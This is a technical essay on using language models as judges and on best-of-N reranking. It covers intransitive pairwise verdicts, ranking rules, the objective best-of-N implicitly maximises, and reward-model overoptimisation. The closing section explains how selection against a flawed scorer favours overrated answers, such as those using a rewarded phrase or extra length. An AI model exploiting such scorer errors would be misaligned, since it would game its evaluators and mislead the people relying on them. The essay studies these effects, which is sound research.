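Sometimes another candidate contains information that should change how the others are ranked. The agreement of eleven solutions out of twelve was one example. Suppose also that a third answer about the car mentions that the manufacturer has recalled the model and will replace the gearbox for free. If that's true, repairing the car may be better advice than selling it, even if the third answer is too badly written to win. A judge that reversed its ranking for this reason would violate menu independence, but it would be no more incoherent than a person who changed their mind after learning of the recall.

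We can distinguish this from an arbitrary menu effect by removing the third answer and adding the fact about the recall to the request. If repairing still ranks above selling, the fact explains the change; otherwise, the judge was reacting to the answer's presence. An unrelated news topic on a list of banking labels provides no comparable fact, so Jev's response to it is hard to defend this way.

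Even a legitimate change of this kind depends partly on chance, because the recall can affect the scores only if a candidate happens to mention it. A system could reduce this problem by collecting the factual claims from all the candidates, checking them, and scoring each answer alone against the same list of facts. The ranking would still depend on which facts appeared in the candidates, but not on how the other answers were worded.

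In a few tasks, the right choice depends on the other options by definition. Teng and colleagues give the examples of "none of the above" and "the odd one out". Such cases should be rare in best-of-N, because each candidate responds to the user's request and not to the other candidates.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) combines the two kinds of scoring. Its method, Runoff, first scores every option alone and shortlists the highest scorers. It then compares the shortlisted options with each other several times, rotating their order so that each appears in every position once. If the shortlist has a fixed length, an added option can affect the result only if it makes the shortlist, where it can change how the other options compare. Runoff was about as accurate as averaging over rotations of the full list, except on reasoning questions, where it was less accurate.

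## What happens when the judge compares pairs?

A pairwise judge names a winner for each pair of answers and gives no scores, so its verdicts can form a cycle.

Many judges may also declare a tie, which allows two more kinds of contradiction.

| Kind | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Cycle | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Mixed | A beats B, B beats C, A ties with C |
| Tie-based | A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C |

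### How often do judges contradict themselves?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made an early measurement of intransitivity on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. They had a judge compare three models' answers to each instruction, two at a time and in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed widely in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21–23% of instructions, however far apart the models were. That is not much better than a judge that tossed a coin for every pair, which would be intransitive 25% of the time because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

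These contradictions largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole benchmark, and they found no cycles among 20 models. But a reranker chooses between answers to one request, so it can't average over hundreds of instructions.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted contradictions between judges' verdicts within sets of four and five answers. Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed.

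| Judge | Sets of 4 with a contradiction | Sets of 5 with a contradiction | Sets of 5, after adding probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Larger sets do worse partly because they contain more triples. A set of four has four triples, and a set of five has ten. A best-of-16 set has 560, so with judges like these it would very probably contain at least one contradiction.

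The last column shows the effect of a repair that uses the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Suppose that, with A shown first, a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better, B 10% and a tie 10%. With B shown first, it gives A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10%. The two verdicts differ, so the usual procedure records a tie. Adding the probabilities from both orders gives A 1.2 and B 0.6, so A wins. The repair also raised the judges' agreement with human-checked verdicts by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points, which suggests that the judges had a real preference in many of the pairs recorded as ties.

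The test that most resembles best-of-N is SAGE, from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It had 13 judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. Six different models wrote the answers in the easy version, while one model wrote all six in the hard version, as in best-of-N. Reversing the order changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdict on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat's on 14.3% and 43.6%. Some of these changes are random noise, because the judges ran at their default settings.

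Feng and colleagues also calculated the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change to leave a consistent ranking. On the hard questions, this averaged 4.08 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. Nearly all of these changes are due to order effects. When a judge's two verdicts on the same pair conflict, at least one must change. With 15 pairs per question, Gemini's 25.0% conflict rate therefore requires at least 3.75 changes on average, and GPT-5-Chat's 43.6% requires at least 6.54. Contradictions between different pairs add little, at least if each conflicting pair can be resolved in whichever direction best fits the ranking.

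A judge may be inconsistent partly because it changes its criteria from pair to pair. To test this, Feng and colleagues had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. Order reversals fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain some of the inconsistency, but probably not most of it.

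### Cycles or ties?

Most of the measured contradictions involve ties. Wang and colleagues found this, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) puts the share in their data at 85–90%. Brocai and Becker also had six small judges compare 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. The rate of full cycles was 0.0% for every judge. Mixed contradictions made up at most 4.9% of triples, and tie-based ones 3.6% to 29.3%.

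A judge can produce tie-based contradictions even when its underlying scores give a consistent ranking. Suppose it scores A at 1.0, B at 1.3 and C at 1.6, but declares a tie whenever the gap is below 0.5. It will tie A with B and B with C, yet prefer C to A. This kind of threshold can't explain mixed contradictions, because if A is noticeably better than B, and B is noticeably better than C, then A's lead over C is larger still.

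How rare cycles are also depends on how researchers ask the question. Recording a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the two options removes many of the unstable verdicts that could complete a cycle. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. They presented each pair in a random order and allowed no ties, so indecision that might otherwise have appeared as a tie could contribute to a cycle.

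They counted cycles with a classical formula that needs only the number of wins for each item. If there are n items and item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of cyclic triples is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all the triples. The second counts the transitive ones, because each contains exactly one item that beats the other two. For three answers, T is 0 if they win 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and 1 if each wins one. Dividing T by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 for a judge with no cycles. For a long list, it is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cyclic. A judge that tosses coins makes about a quarter of triples cyclic, so it scores about 0.

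Pokharel and colleagues found that r stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew, whereas in their version of the Bradley-Terry model it falls towards zero. This contrast is weaker evidence about the judges than it seems. In the model, each new item extends the range of quality, so most triples eventually contain items that are far apart and easy to rank. In the experiment, the smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every size for any judge.

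Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest consistency on three of the four datasets, yet its final rankings were the most stable from run to run on all four. Llama 3 8B had the highest consistency on every dataset, but its rankings were never the most stable. A judge can have either property without the other, since it could repeat the same cycle every time, or follow a perfectly transitive ranking that changed at random between runs.

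### Does inconsistency on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about these failures, because they occur mostly when two texts are nearly equal. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the readability pairs that were furthest apart in the human ratings, but on only 66% of the closest pairs.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors on close pairs also do little harm to the ranking. If two texts differ in score by Δ, one verdict is exp(Δ) times as likely as the other, so reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood by Δ. This change is tiny for a close pair but large for a distant one, where a reversed verdict is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake.

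The results fit this argument. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs predicted the accuracy of the ranking well (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on close pairs hardly did (0.25). The difference is large, although the sample is small.

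Position effects also varied by task. The GPT and Ministral judges mostly favoured the first text when they compared readability and the second when they compared essays, so engineers can't remove the bias by always correcting in the same direction.

This argument is more reassuring for someone ranking 200 texts than for someone building a reranker. In best-of-N, one generator writes all the candidates, so many pairs will be close, and only the top place matters. Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal answers does little harm, but a judge may also fail to distinguish answers that differ a good deal, which reduces the benefit of reranking.

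### What do single scores hide?

Landesberg's main test measured this loss with 5,000 requests and four answers to each. GPT-5 rated each answer alone from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. Its scores tied on 67% of pairs, and two or more answers almost always shared the top score. With ties broken at random, the system captured 21.0% of the possible gain, where a random pick scores 0% and the best available answer scores 100%.

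A standard check would have missed the problem. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all the answers, which many engineers would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. The judge was better at recognising which requests had received good answers overall, and that doesn't help a system choose between answers to one request.

When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, the share of the gain captured rose to the 61.2% mentioned earlier. Across the 7,000 matched pairs in that test, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Still, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference ratings favoured one. When it compared those answers directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

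The evidence for larger candidate sets is mixed. In an exploratory test with four answers, adding up the available comparisons captured 51.3% of the gain, compared with 20.7% for single scores. But hardly any requests had all six comparisons that four answers require. A follow-up that made all six comparisons got the opposite result.

| Judge | Requests | Gain captured, single scores | Gain captured, all six comparisons |
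|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons did worse with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's single scores captured far more of the gain here than in the main test, so this test didn't closely repeat the main one. Comparing answers clearly helped GPT-5 choose between two, but it's uncertain whether it helps with four.

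A judge's direct scores and pairwise comparisons can also give different verdicts. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its comparisons on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones, and no other judge's matched more often. Tied scores may explain much of the disagreement.

Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, also reduces ties without comparing pairs. A judge that outputs a score of 4 usually gives other scores some probability too. If it gives 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, its average score is 4.4. If the other 40% is on 3 instead, the average is 3.6. The most likely score is 4 in both cases. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that on a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those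 tied pairs, the average scores were right about 70% of the time. Asking for scores from 1 to 99 helped much less, and GPT-4o's ties rose to 20%.

The average is still a single number for each answer, so rankings based on it are still guaranteed to be transitive. The same researchers found a similar benefit when judges compared pairs. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was 56.7% accurate when they chose a winner in each order and then combined the verdicts, and 73.1% accurate when they combined its probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner.

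### Getting back to one answer

A system that compares pairs needs a rule for turning the verdicts into a choice. In the car example, the rule can matter a lot if repairing beats selling, selling beats leasing, and leasing beats repairing.

In a knockout, the judge compares two answers, then compares the winner with the third. The judge prefers repairing to selling, selling to leasing, and leasing to repairing. The bracket therefore determines the result, because whichever answer sits out the first match wins. For example, if repairing meets selling first, repairing wins and then loses to leasing.

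A Borda count adds up each answer's wins over the others. Here every answer has one win, so all three tie. They also tie under a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a round robin, in which every answer meets every other. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Because each answer has one win and one loss, those scores are equal, and the model predicts that each comparison is a coin toss.

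The remaining method compares every candidate with one fixed answer, called the anchor. If repairing is the anchor, leasing beats it and selling loses to it, so the ranking is leasing, repairing, selling. Repairing comes first if selling is the anchor, and selling comes first if leasing is the anchor.

| Method | Comparisons for 64 answers | Winner in the three-answer cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 63 | The answer that sits out the first match |
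| Borda count | 2,016 | Three-way tie |
| Round robin with Bradley-Terry fit | 2,016 | Three-way tie |
| Fixed anchor, chosen from the candidates | 63 | The answer that beats the anchor |

Showing each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

Cycles don't always affect the choice. If one answer beats every other, it wins a knockout under any bracket, even if the other answers form cycles. It also wins a Borda count based on plain verdicts, because no other answer can win all its comparisons.

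The strength of each preference can break the tie. Suppose the judge prefers repairing to selling 90% of the time, selling to leasing 60% of the time, and leasing to repairing 60% of the time. Adding up each option's win rates gives repairing 1.3, leasing 1.0 and selling 0.7. Repairing ranks first because its large win over selling outweighs its small loss to leasing. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, with scores of about 0.42 for repairing, 0 for leasing and −0.42 for selling. It predicts that repairing would beat leasing 60% of the time, although the judge preferred leasing 60% of the time.

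But the choice now depends on whether the generator suggested selling, the answer that came last. Without it, the system would have compared only repairing and leasing, and leasing would have won. The ranking within each candidate set is transitive and every pairwise verdict stays the same, but the method still violates menu independence.

An anchor avoids this if engineers fix it for each request and don't take it from the candidates. An answer's chance of beating a fixed anchor is a score that depends only on that answer, so the proof for single scores applies again. A plain win or loss would only divide the candidates into two groups. But the choice of anchor can decide the ranking, as it does in the car example.

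Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters when a judge ranks models across a benchmark. They used each of 22 models as the anchor and made about 866,000 comparisons with five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, which produced a ranking that correlated at 0.957 with the one from the full round robin. The worst was o3, the strongest model, at 0.818. o3 beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 test items, so those items gave no information about how the rivals compared with each other. The same would happen in a reranker if the anchor answer were much better or worse than all the candidates.

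### What does a forced ranking gain and lose?

A forced ranking lets the system finish instead of going round a cycle forever. Combining many comparisons can also make a ranking more accurate. Xu and colleagues ranked models by a round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit instead of by win rates against a single baseline. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. They also designed a tournament that matches each new model with opponents near its estimated level, so adding a model to a list of 20 takes about 5 matches instead of 19.

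These gains are easiest to justify when the judge has an underlying ranking and its errors are mostly noise, because extra comparisons then help recover that ranking. If the judge's preferences really are circular, no such ranking exists. A system that follows the judge on every pair must then violate menu independence when it chooses among all three answers. Using a fixed ranking avoids this, but it means overruling the judge on at least one pair.

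Equal Bradley-Terry scores for three answers could come from a judge that tied every pair or from one whose firm preferences form a cycle. If the judge tied them, any of the three is a reasonable choice; otherwise, it prefers another answer to whichever one is chosen. Repeating the comparisons with each pair in both orders helps to distinguish these cases, because a cycle caused by noise should tend to disappear, while a real one should return. Pokharel and colleagues point out that if a judge's verdicts contain many cycles, a household's place in the housing queue depends partly on how the software happens to resolve them.

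## What does the combined system maximise?

For a fixed request and a fixed pointwise scorer, best-of-N acts as if it were maximising the logarithm of an answer's percentile rank among the generator's answers, minus a penalty for departing from what the generator usually writes. The scorer affects the choice only through the order in which it ranks the answers. This follows from how often the system returns each answer, which can be calculated exactly with elementary probability.

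### How often each answer wins

Let F(y) be the percentile rank of an answer y, the share of the generator's answers to this request that score no higher than y. Let F₋(y) be the share that score strictly lower. The chance that none of the N candidates scores above y is F(y)^N. That includes the cases in which every candidate scores below y, which have probability F₋(y)^N and in which y is absent. Subtracting them leaves

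P(system returns y) = F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N.

Beirami and colleagues prove this on the assumption that no two different answers have the same score.

Suppose the generator gives only three pieces of advice about the old car, with the same scores as before.

| Advice | Score | Generator's share | F | Share at N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the car | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
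| B: sell it and buy a newer used one | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.574 | 0.437 | 0.038 |
| C: repair it if the bill is low enough | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.185 | 0.560 | 0.962 |

At N = 4 the system mostly recommends selling, which is neither the generator's most common advice nor the option the scorer rates highest. The highest-rated option, C, becomes the most common recommendation only when N is large enough for C to appear in most candidate sets.

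Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, which simplifies the formula. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives that the winner's percentile rank u has density N·u^(N−1). Selection multiplies the frequency of answers at that rank by the same factor. With 16 candidates, the very best answers become 16 times as frequent, those at the 90th percentile become 3.3 times as frequent, those at the 83rd percentile stay as frequent as before, and those at the median become about 2,000 times rarer.

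### From frequencies to an objective

To find what this distribution maximises, it helps to start with reinforcement learning, where engineers choose the objective in advance. They retrain the generator to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour, by maximising

average score − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the retrained model gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible distribution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that any other distribution falls short by exactly β times its KL divergence from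 this one.

At Google DeepMind, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, worked in the other direction, from best-of-N's output to an objective. Write p(y) for the generator's probability of y, which equals F(y) − F₋(y). The formula for the output then factors into

p(y) × F(y)^(N−1) × [1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1)], where q = F₋(y)/F(y).

The middle factor equals exp((N−1) log F(y)). That is the reinforcement-learning solution when the score is log F(y) and β is 1/(N−1). Leaving the bracket aside for a moment, best-of-N therefore maximises

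average of log F(y) − KL divergence / (N−1).

The bracket corrects for repeated answers. It lies between 1, for the worst answer, and N. A rare answer gets the full benefit of N chances to appear, but a common one gets less because appearing twice doesn't help it. If every answer is rare, the bracket is close to N for nearly all of them, and a factor that all answers share cancels when we rescale. We can therefore usually ignore the bracket for essays and proofs. It matters for the car advice, where leaving it out would change the shares at N = 4 from 24%, 57% and 19% to 48%, 42% and 10%.

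Amini, Vieira and colleagues asked the same question at about the same time in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024). Their answer includes a lower bound with nearly the same form, (N−1) times the average log percentile rank, minus the KL divergence. Their rank, however, counts only answers that score strictly lower.

The logarithm makes the bottom of the ranking matter most. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd counts as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so Sessa and colleagues describe the objective as avoiding bad answers more than seeking excellent ones. That description fits small N better than large N. At N = 64 the KL penalty has a weight of only 1/63, so small differences matter even near the top, and selection boosts the probability of an answer at the 99th percentile about 400 times as much as that of one at the 90th.

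### What the scorer and the generator each contribute

The scorer enters the objective only through F, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The generator affects the objective in two ways. It sets the scale, because an answer's percentile rank depends on what else the generator tends to write. The KL penalty also pulls the system towards the generator's distribution, which is why the system can still return the stock answer at small N even when the scorer ranks it last.

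N determines how much the output depends on the ranking rather than on the generator's own probabilities. At N = 1, the output is simply a sample from the generator. As N grows without limit, the system approaches certainty of choosing the top-ranked answer that the generator can produce. Repeated selection multiplies N, so taking the best of four answers that are each the best of four gives exactly the best-of-16 distribution.

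Replacing the generator changes an answer's utility even when the scorer rates that answer the same as before, because the generator supplies the scale. Suppose two generators can both write texts A, B and C about the car, among thousands of others. Most of the weaker generator's advice scores below all three, while most of the stronger generator's advice scores between B and C.

| Text | Score | Rank under weaker generator | Utility (log rank) | Rank under stronger generator | Utility (log rank) |
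|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair | 0.7 | 60% | −0.51 | 10% | −2.30 |
| B: sell | 1.1 | 90% | −0.11 | 20% | −1.61 |
| C: repair if the bill is low | 2.0 | 99% | −0.01 | 90% | −0.11 |

The order is the same under both generators, but the gaps between the utilities differ. Those gaps determine whether B for certain is better than a coin toss between C and A, which the ranking alone couldn't settle. The toss here decides which text the user gets, and the comparison leaves out the KL penalty. Under the weaker generator, the toss has an average utility of −0.26, below B's −0.11. Under the stronger one, it averages −1.20, above B's −1.61. So a laboratory that upgrades its generator changes which gambles are better by the combined system's utilities, even if it leaves the scorer alone.

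The same dependence explains how the travel system's choices could form a cycle even with a perfectly consistent scorer. When the user allows only Ghent and Lisbon, Lisbon's percentile rank is 2/3, because Ghent outranks it and makes up a third of the proposals. When the user allows only Lisbon and Paris, Lisbon's rank is 1. With all three cities allowed, it is 6/7. The system maximises its objective every time, but each menu changes that objective by changing both the utilities and the distribution of proposals the system has to stay close to. Utility theory doesn't require choices made under three different objectives to be consistent with each other.

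Percentile ranks don't depend on the arbitrary constants of Bradley-Terry training, but they also discard information about how much is at stake in each request. Moving from the median answer to the best one is always worth log 2, or 0.69, whether the better answer corrects a dangerous medical error or removes a clumsy phrase.

### Doesn't every system maximise something?

One obvious reason to be suspicious of this result is that we can get a similar one for any output distribution that uses only answers the generator can produce. If we define each answer's score as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in that distribution to its probability under the generator, the reinforcement-learning formula with β = 1 gives back that distribution. A system that always returned the worst of its N candidates would therefore be maximising something in this sense, and so would one that picked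 a candidate at random. This is Rohin Shah's objection again, applied to probabilities.

The log-percentile objective uses the same utility function for every value of N. This is exact when answers never repeat; otherwise it needs a correction that varies with N. Someone who knew the ranks could predict the output at N = 64 from the output at N = 4 by changing only the weight on the KL penalty. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that one pool of scored answers with known quality is enough to calculate the average output quality at every N up to the size of the pool.

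The prediction fails once the generator or the menu changes. I therefore read the objective as a compact description of a particular generator, scorer and request, not as a goal the system keeps across situations.

### How far does the output move from the generator?

When answers never repeat, the KL divergence has a simple formula. Selection multiplies the frequency of an answer at rank u by N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is the average of log N + (N−1) log u over the winners. The average of log u among winners is −1/N, which gives

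KL divergence = log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula's value grows slowly, from 0.64 at N = 4 to 3.17 at N = 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treated as always exact, is only an upper bound, and that its error can grow without limit. In their example with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, because selection can at most double the frequency of the good answer, but the formula keeps rising with N. The formula works well when N draws are unlikely to produce the same answer twice. For requests like "What is the capital of France?", they found it loose even at an N of about 20.

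They also bounded the win rate, the chance that the system's answer outscores a fresh answer from the generator, counting ties as half. Suppose N + 1 answers are drawn and the system gets N of them. Without ties, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the system wins N times in N + 1. Ties can only lower that figure. The car advice has many repeated answers, so it falls below both bounds.

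| N | KL formula | Actual KL, car advice | Highest possible win rate | Actual win rate, car advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80.0% | 73.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.58 | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 98.5% | 96.9% |

The win rate is calculated from the scorer's own scores, so a high win rate doesn't prove that the answers are good. In the WebGPT experiment, people preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time. Scorer error and disagreement among people both lower that figure.

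Researchers compare methods by the win rate they achieve at a given KL divergence, since a system that stays close to its generator should keep most of the generator's other abilities. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-N is essentially optimal by this standard. The exact optimum uses the percentile rank as the score, while best-of-N uses its logarithm. For answers that never repeat, no method with the same KL divergence as best-of-4 can win more than 80.4% of the time, and best-of-4 wins 80.0%. At N = 16 the two figures agree to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

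A simple alternative is to keep sampling until an answer's score reaches a threshold. Beirami and colleagues' formulas imply that reaching an 80% win rate this way takes 2.5 draws on average, compared with four for best-of-4, but gives a KL divergence from the generator of 0.92 rather than 0.64. Which rule is better depends on whether saving computation or staying close to the generator matters more.

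A near-optimal trade-off isn't enough to identify the system's objective. In a model with three possible answers, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N and the exact optimum could produce very different output distributions even when their trade-offs were very close. Two systems with similar trade-offs can therefore give users different answers.

### When the size of the score counts

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so the gaps between them affect the result. The next table shows the result for the car advice with β = 0.5, first with the original scores and then with the squashed ones from earlier (0.60, 0.80 and 0.96).

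| Advice | Best-of-4, either set of scores | Reinforcement learning, original scores | Reinforcement learning, squashed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair | 24% | 36% | 60% |
| B: sell | 57% | 29% | 32% |
| C: repair if the bill is low | 19% | 35% | 9% |

Squashing the scores cuts C's share from 35% to 9% under reinforcement learning and changes nothing under best-of-4.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, when no two answers share a score, the two methods' outputs match exactly if and only if the scores have a ceiling and become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it. If the ceiling is 2.0 and half the answers score below 1.5, then a quarter must score below 1.0 and an eighth below 0.5. In other words, the score must already be the log of the answer's percentile rank, apart from its units and zero point.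 Nothing in reward model training makes scores follow that pattern.

They also prove that the difference per token between the two outputs vanishes as answers get longer, if the score is a sum of local contributions from neighbouring pieces of text. The total difference may not vanish, and N has to grow exponentially with length. For a 500-token answer with a KL divergence of 0.1 per token, N would be about 5 × 10²¹.

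Faria and Smith (2025, *Sample, Don't Search*) derive a rough equivalence between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, under what they call strong assumptions and for scores that follow a bell curve. The equivalent β shrinks as N grows, from about 0.62 standard deviations of the score at N = 16 to 0.45 at N = 64. They contrast best-of-N with their own method, QAlign, which repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects the change according to the scores. Extra computation brings QAlign closer to one fixed target distribution, but it changes the target of best-of-N.

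Best-of-N has a practical advantage because it uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate scorer in reinforcement learning. The formula suggests one reason. If a scorer ranked every answer correctly but its scores all fell within a range of 0.01, reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 would barely change the generator, while best-of-N would be unaffected.

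Researchers disagree about whether ignoring the gaps loses anything valuable. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a true numerical reward exists when people only compare answers. They therefore judge methods by win rate, and prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by that measure if the scorer's comparisons are accurate enough. Their doubt is reasonable for the data that most reward models learn from, but less convincing for people, who could readily put a price on better answers when Whitfill and Slocum asked them to. Those prices contain information about how much the improvements matter, which best-of-N cannot use however accurately a scorer learns them.

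### Training the generator for selection

The generator has stayed fixed so far, but a laboratory can also train it with the selection step in mind, by maximising the expected best score among k samples minus a KL penalty. This objective differs from that of best-of-N itself. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) solved it exactly in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. When answers are simply right or wrong, the solution is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward on each question multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the trained model's success rate on that question. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it gets right 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard questions and nearly ignores those on which at least one of four attempts will almost certainly succeed.

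*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) concludes that when only the best of N attempts counts, average attempts contribute almost nothing to training, and a generator may fail N − 1 times as long as its answers vary enough to include one good answer. The paper presents this as a theoretical justification for training models that are less coherent on average but more capable at their best. A laboratory that optimised the whole system could therefore end up with a less consistent generator than it started with, and users would notice little change as long as the scorer kept picking good attempts.

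## What happens when the scorer is wrong and N grows?

Best-of-N selection favours answers that the scorer overrates, and a larger N tends to include more of them among the candidates. Ranking by a fixed score is always consistent, even when the score is wrong.

The proxy reward is the score the system uses to choose an output, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure. Overoptimisation means selecting so strongly on the proxy reward that the true reward levels off or falls.

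### How selection finds errors

Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average. The winner's error therefore averages 1.25, the same as its quality, although the average error across all the generator's answers is zero.

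A perfect scorer would have found answers with an average quality of 1.77. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for this normal case. Quality's share of the winner's score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances.

Quality still rises with N in this example, but slowly. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 log N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to set an upper limit on what any selection method can achieve. Independent normal errors therefore reduce the benefit of selection but never make a larger N harmful.

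Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose a second scorer rates 999 out of 1,000 answers accurately but overrates the other one by 10 points, perhaps because it learned to reward a certain phrase.

| N | Winner's average quality, normal errors | Winner's average quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 1.10 |

The candidate set contains an overrated answer only 1.6% of the time at N = 16 but 63% of the time at N = 1,000, where that answer wins almost regardless of its quality. A test on random pairs of answers would not reveal this problem. The second scorer orders 99.9% of pairs correctly and the first only 75%, yet the first is the better choice at N = 1,000.

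Quality would eventually recover because these errors are all the same size. A very large candidate set contains many overrated answers, and the system picks the best of them. Quality may not recover if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value rises. Larger samples then continue to contain much larger errors.

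*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a system accepts only answers that score above a rising threshold. It assumes that the scorer's error is independent of the answer's quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted answers falls back to the generator's own average, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an excellent answer. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

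Best-of-N has some protection against runaway scores that reinforcement learning lacks. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a retrained generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy tails, best-of-N's score can grow only as a power of log N. This limit doesn't ensure that quality rises with the score. Kwa and colleagues suggest a reward function with a ceiling as one remedy for reinforcement learning, but it may have no effect on best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

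Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails when they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. The scores looked approximately normal. That is reassuring about those texts, but they acknowledge that error and quality are probably not independent in real reward models. For example, a scorer that scores length as if it were thoroughness makes its largest errors on long answers.

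### When wrong answers score more erratically

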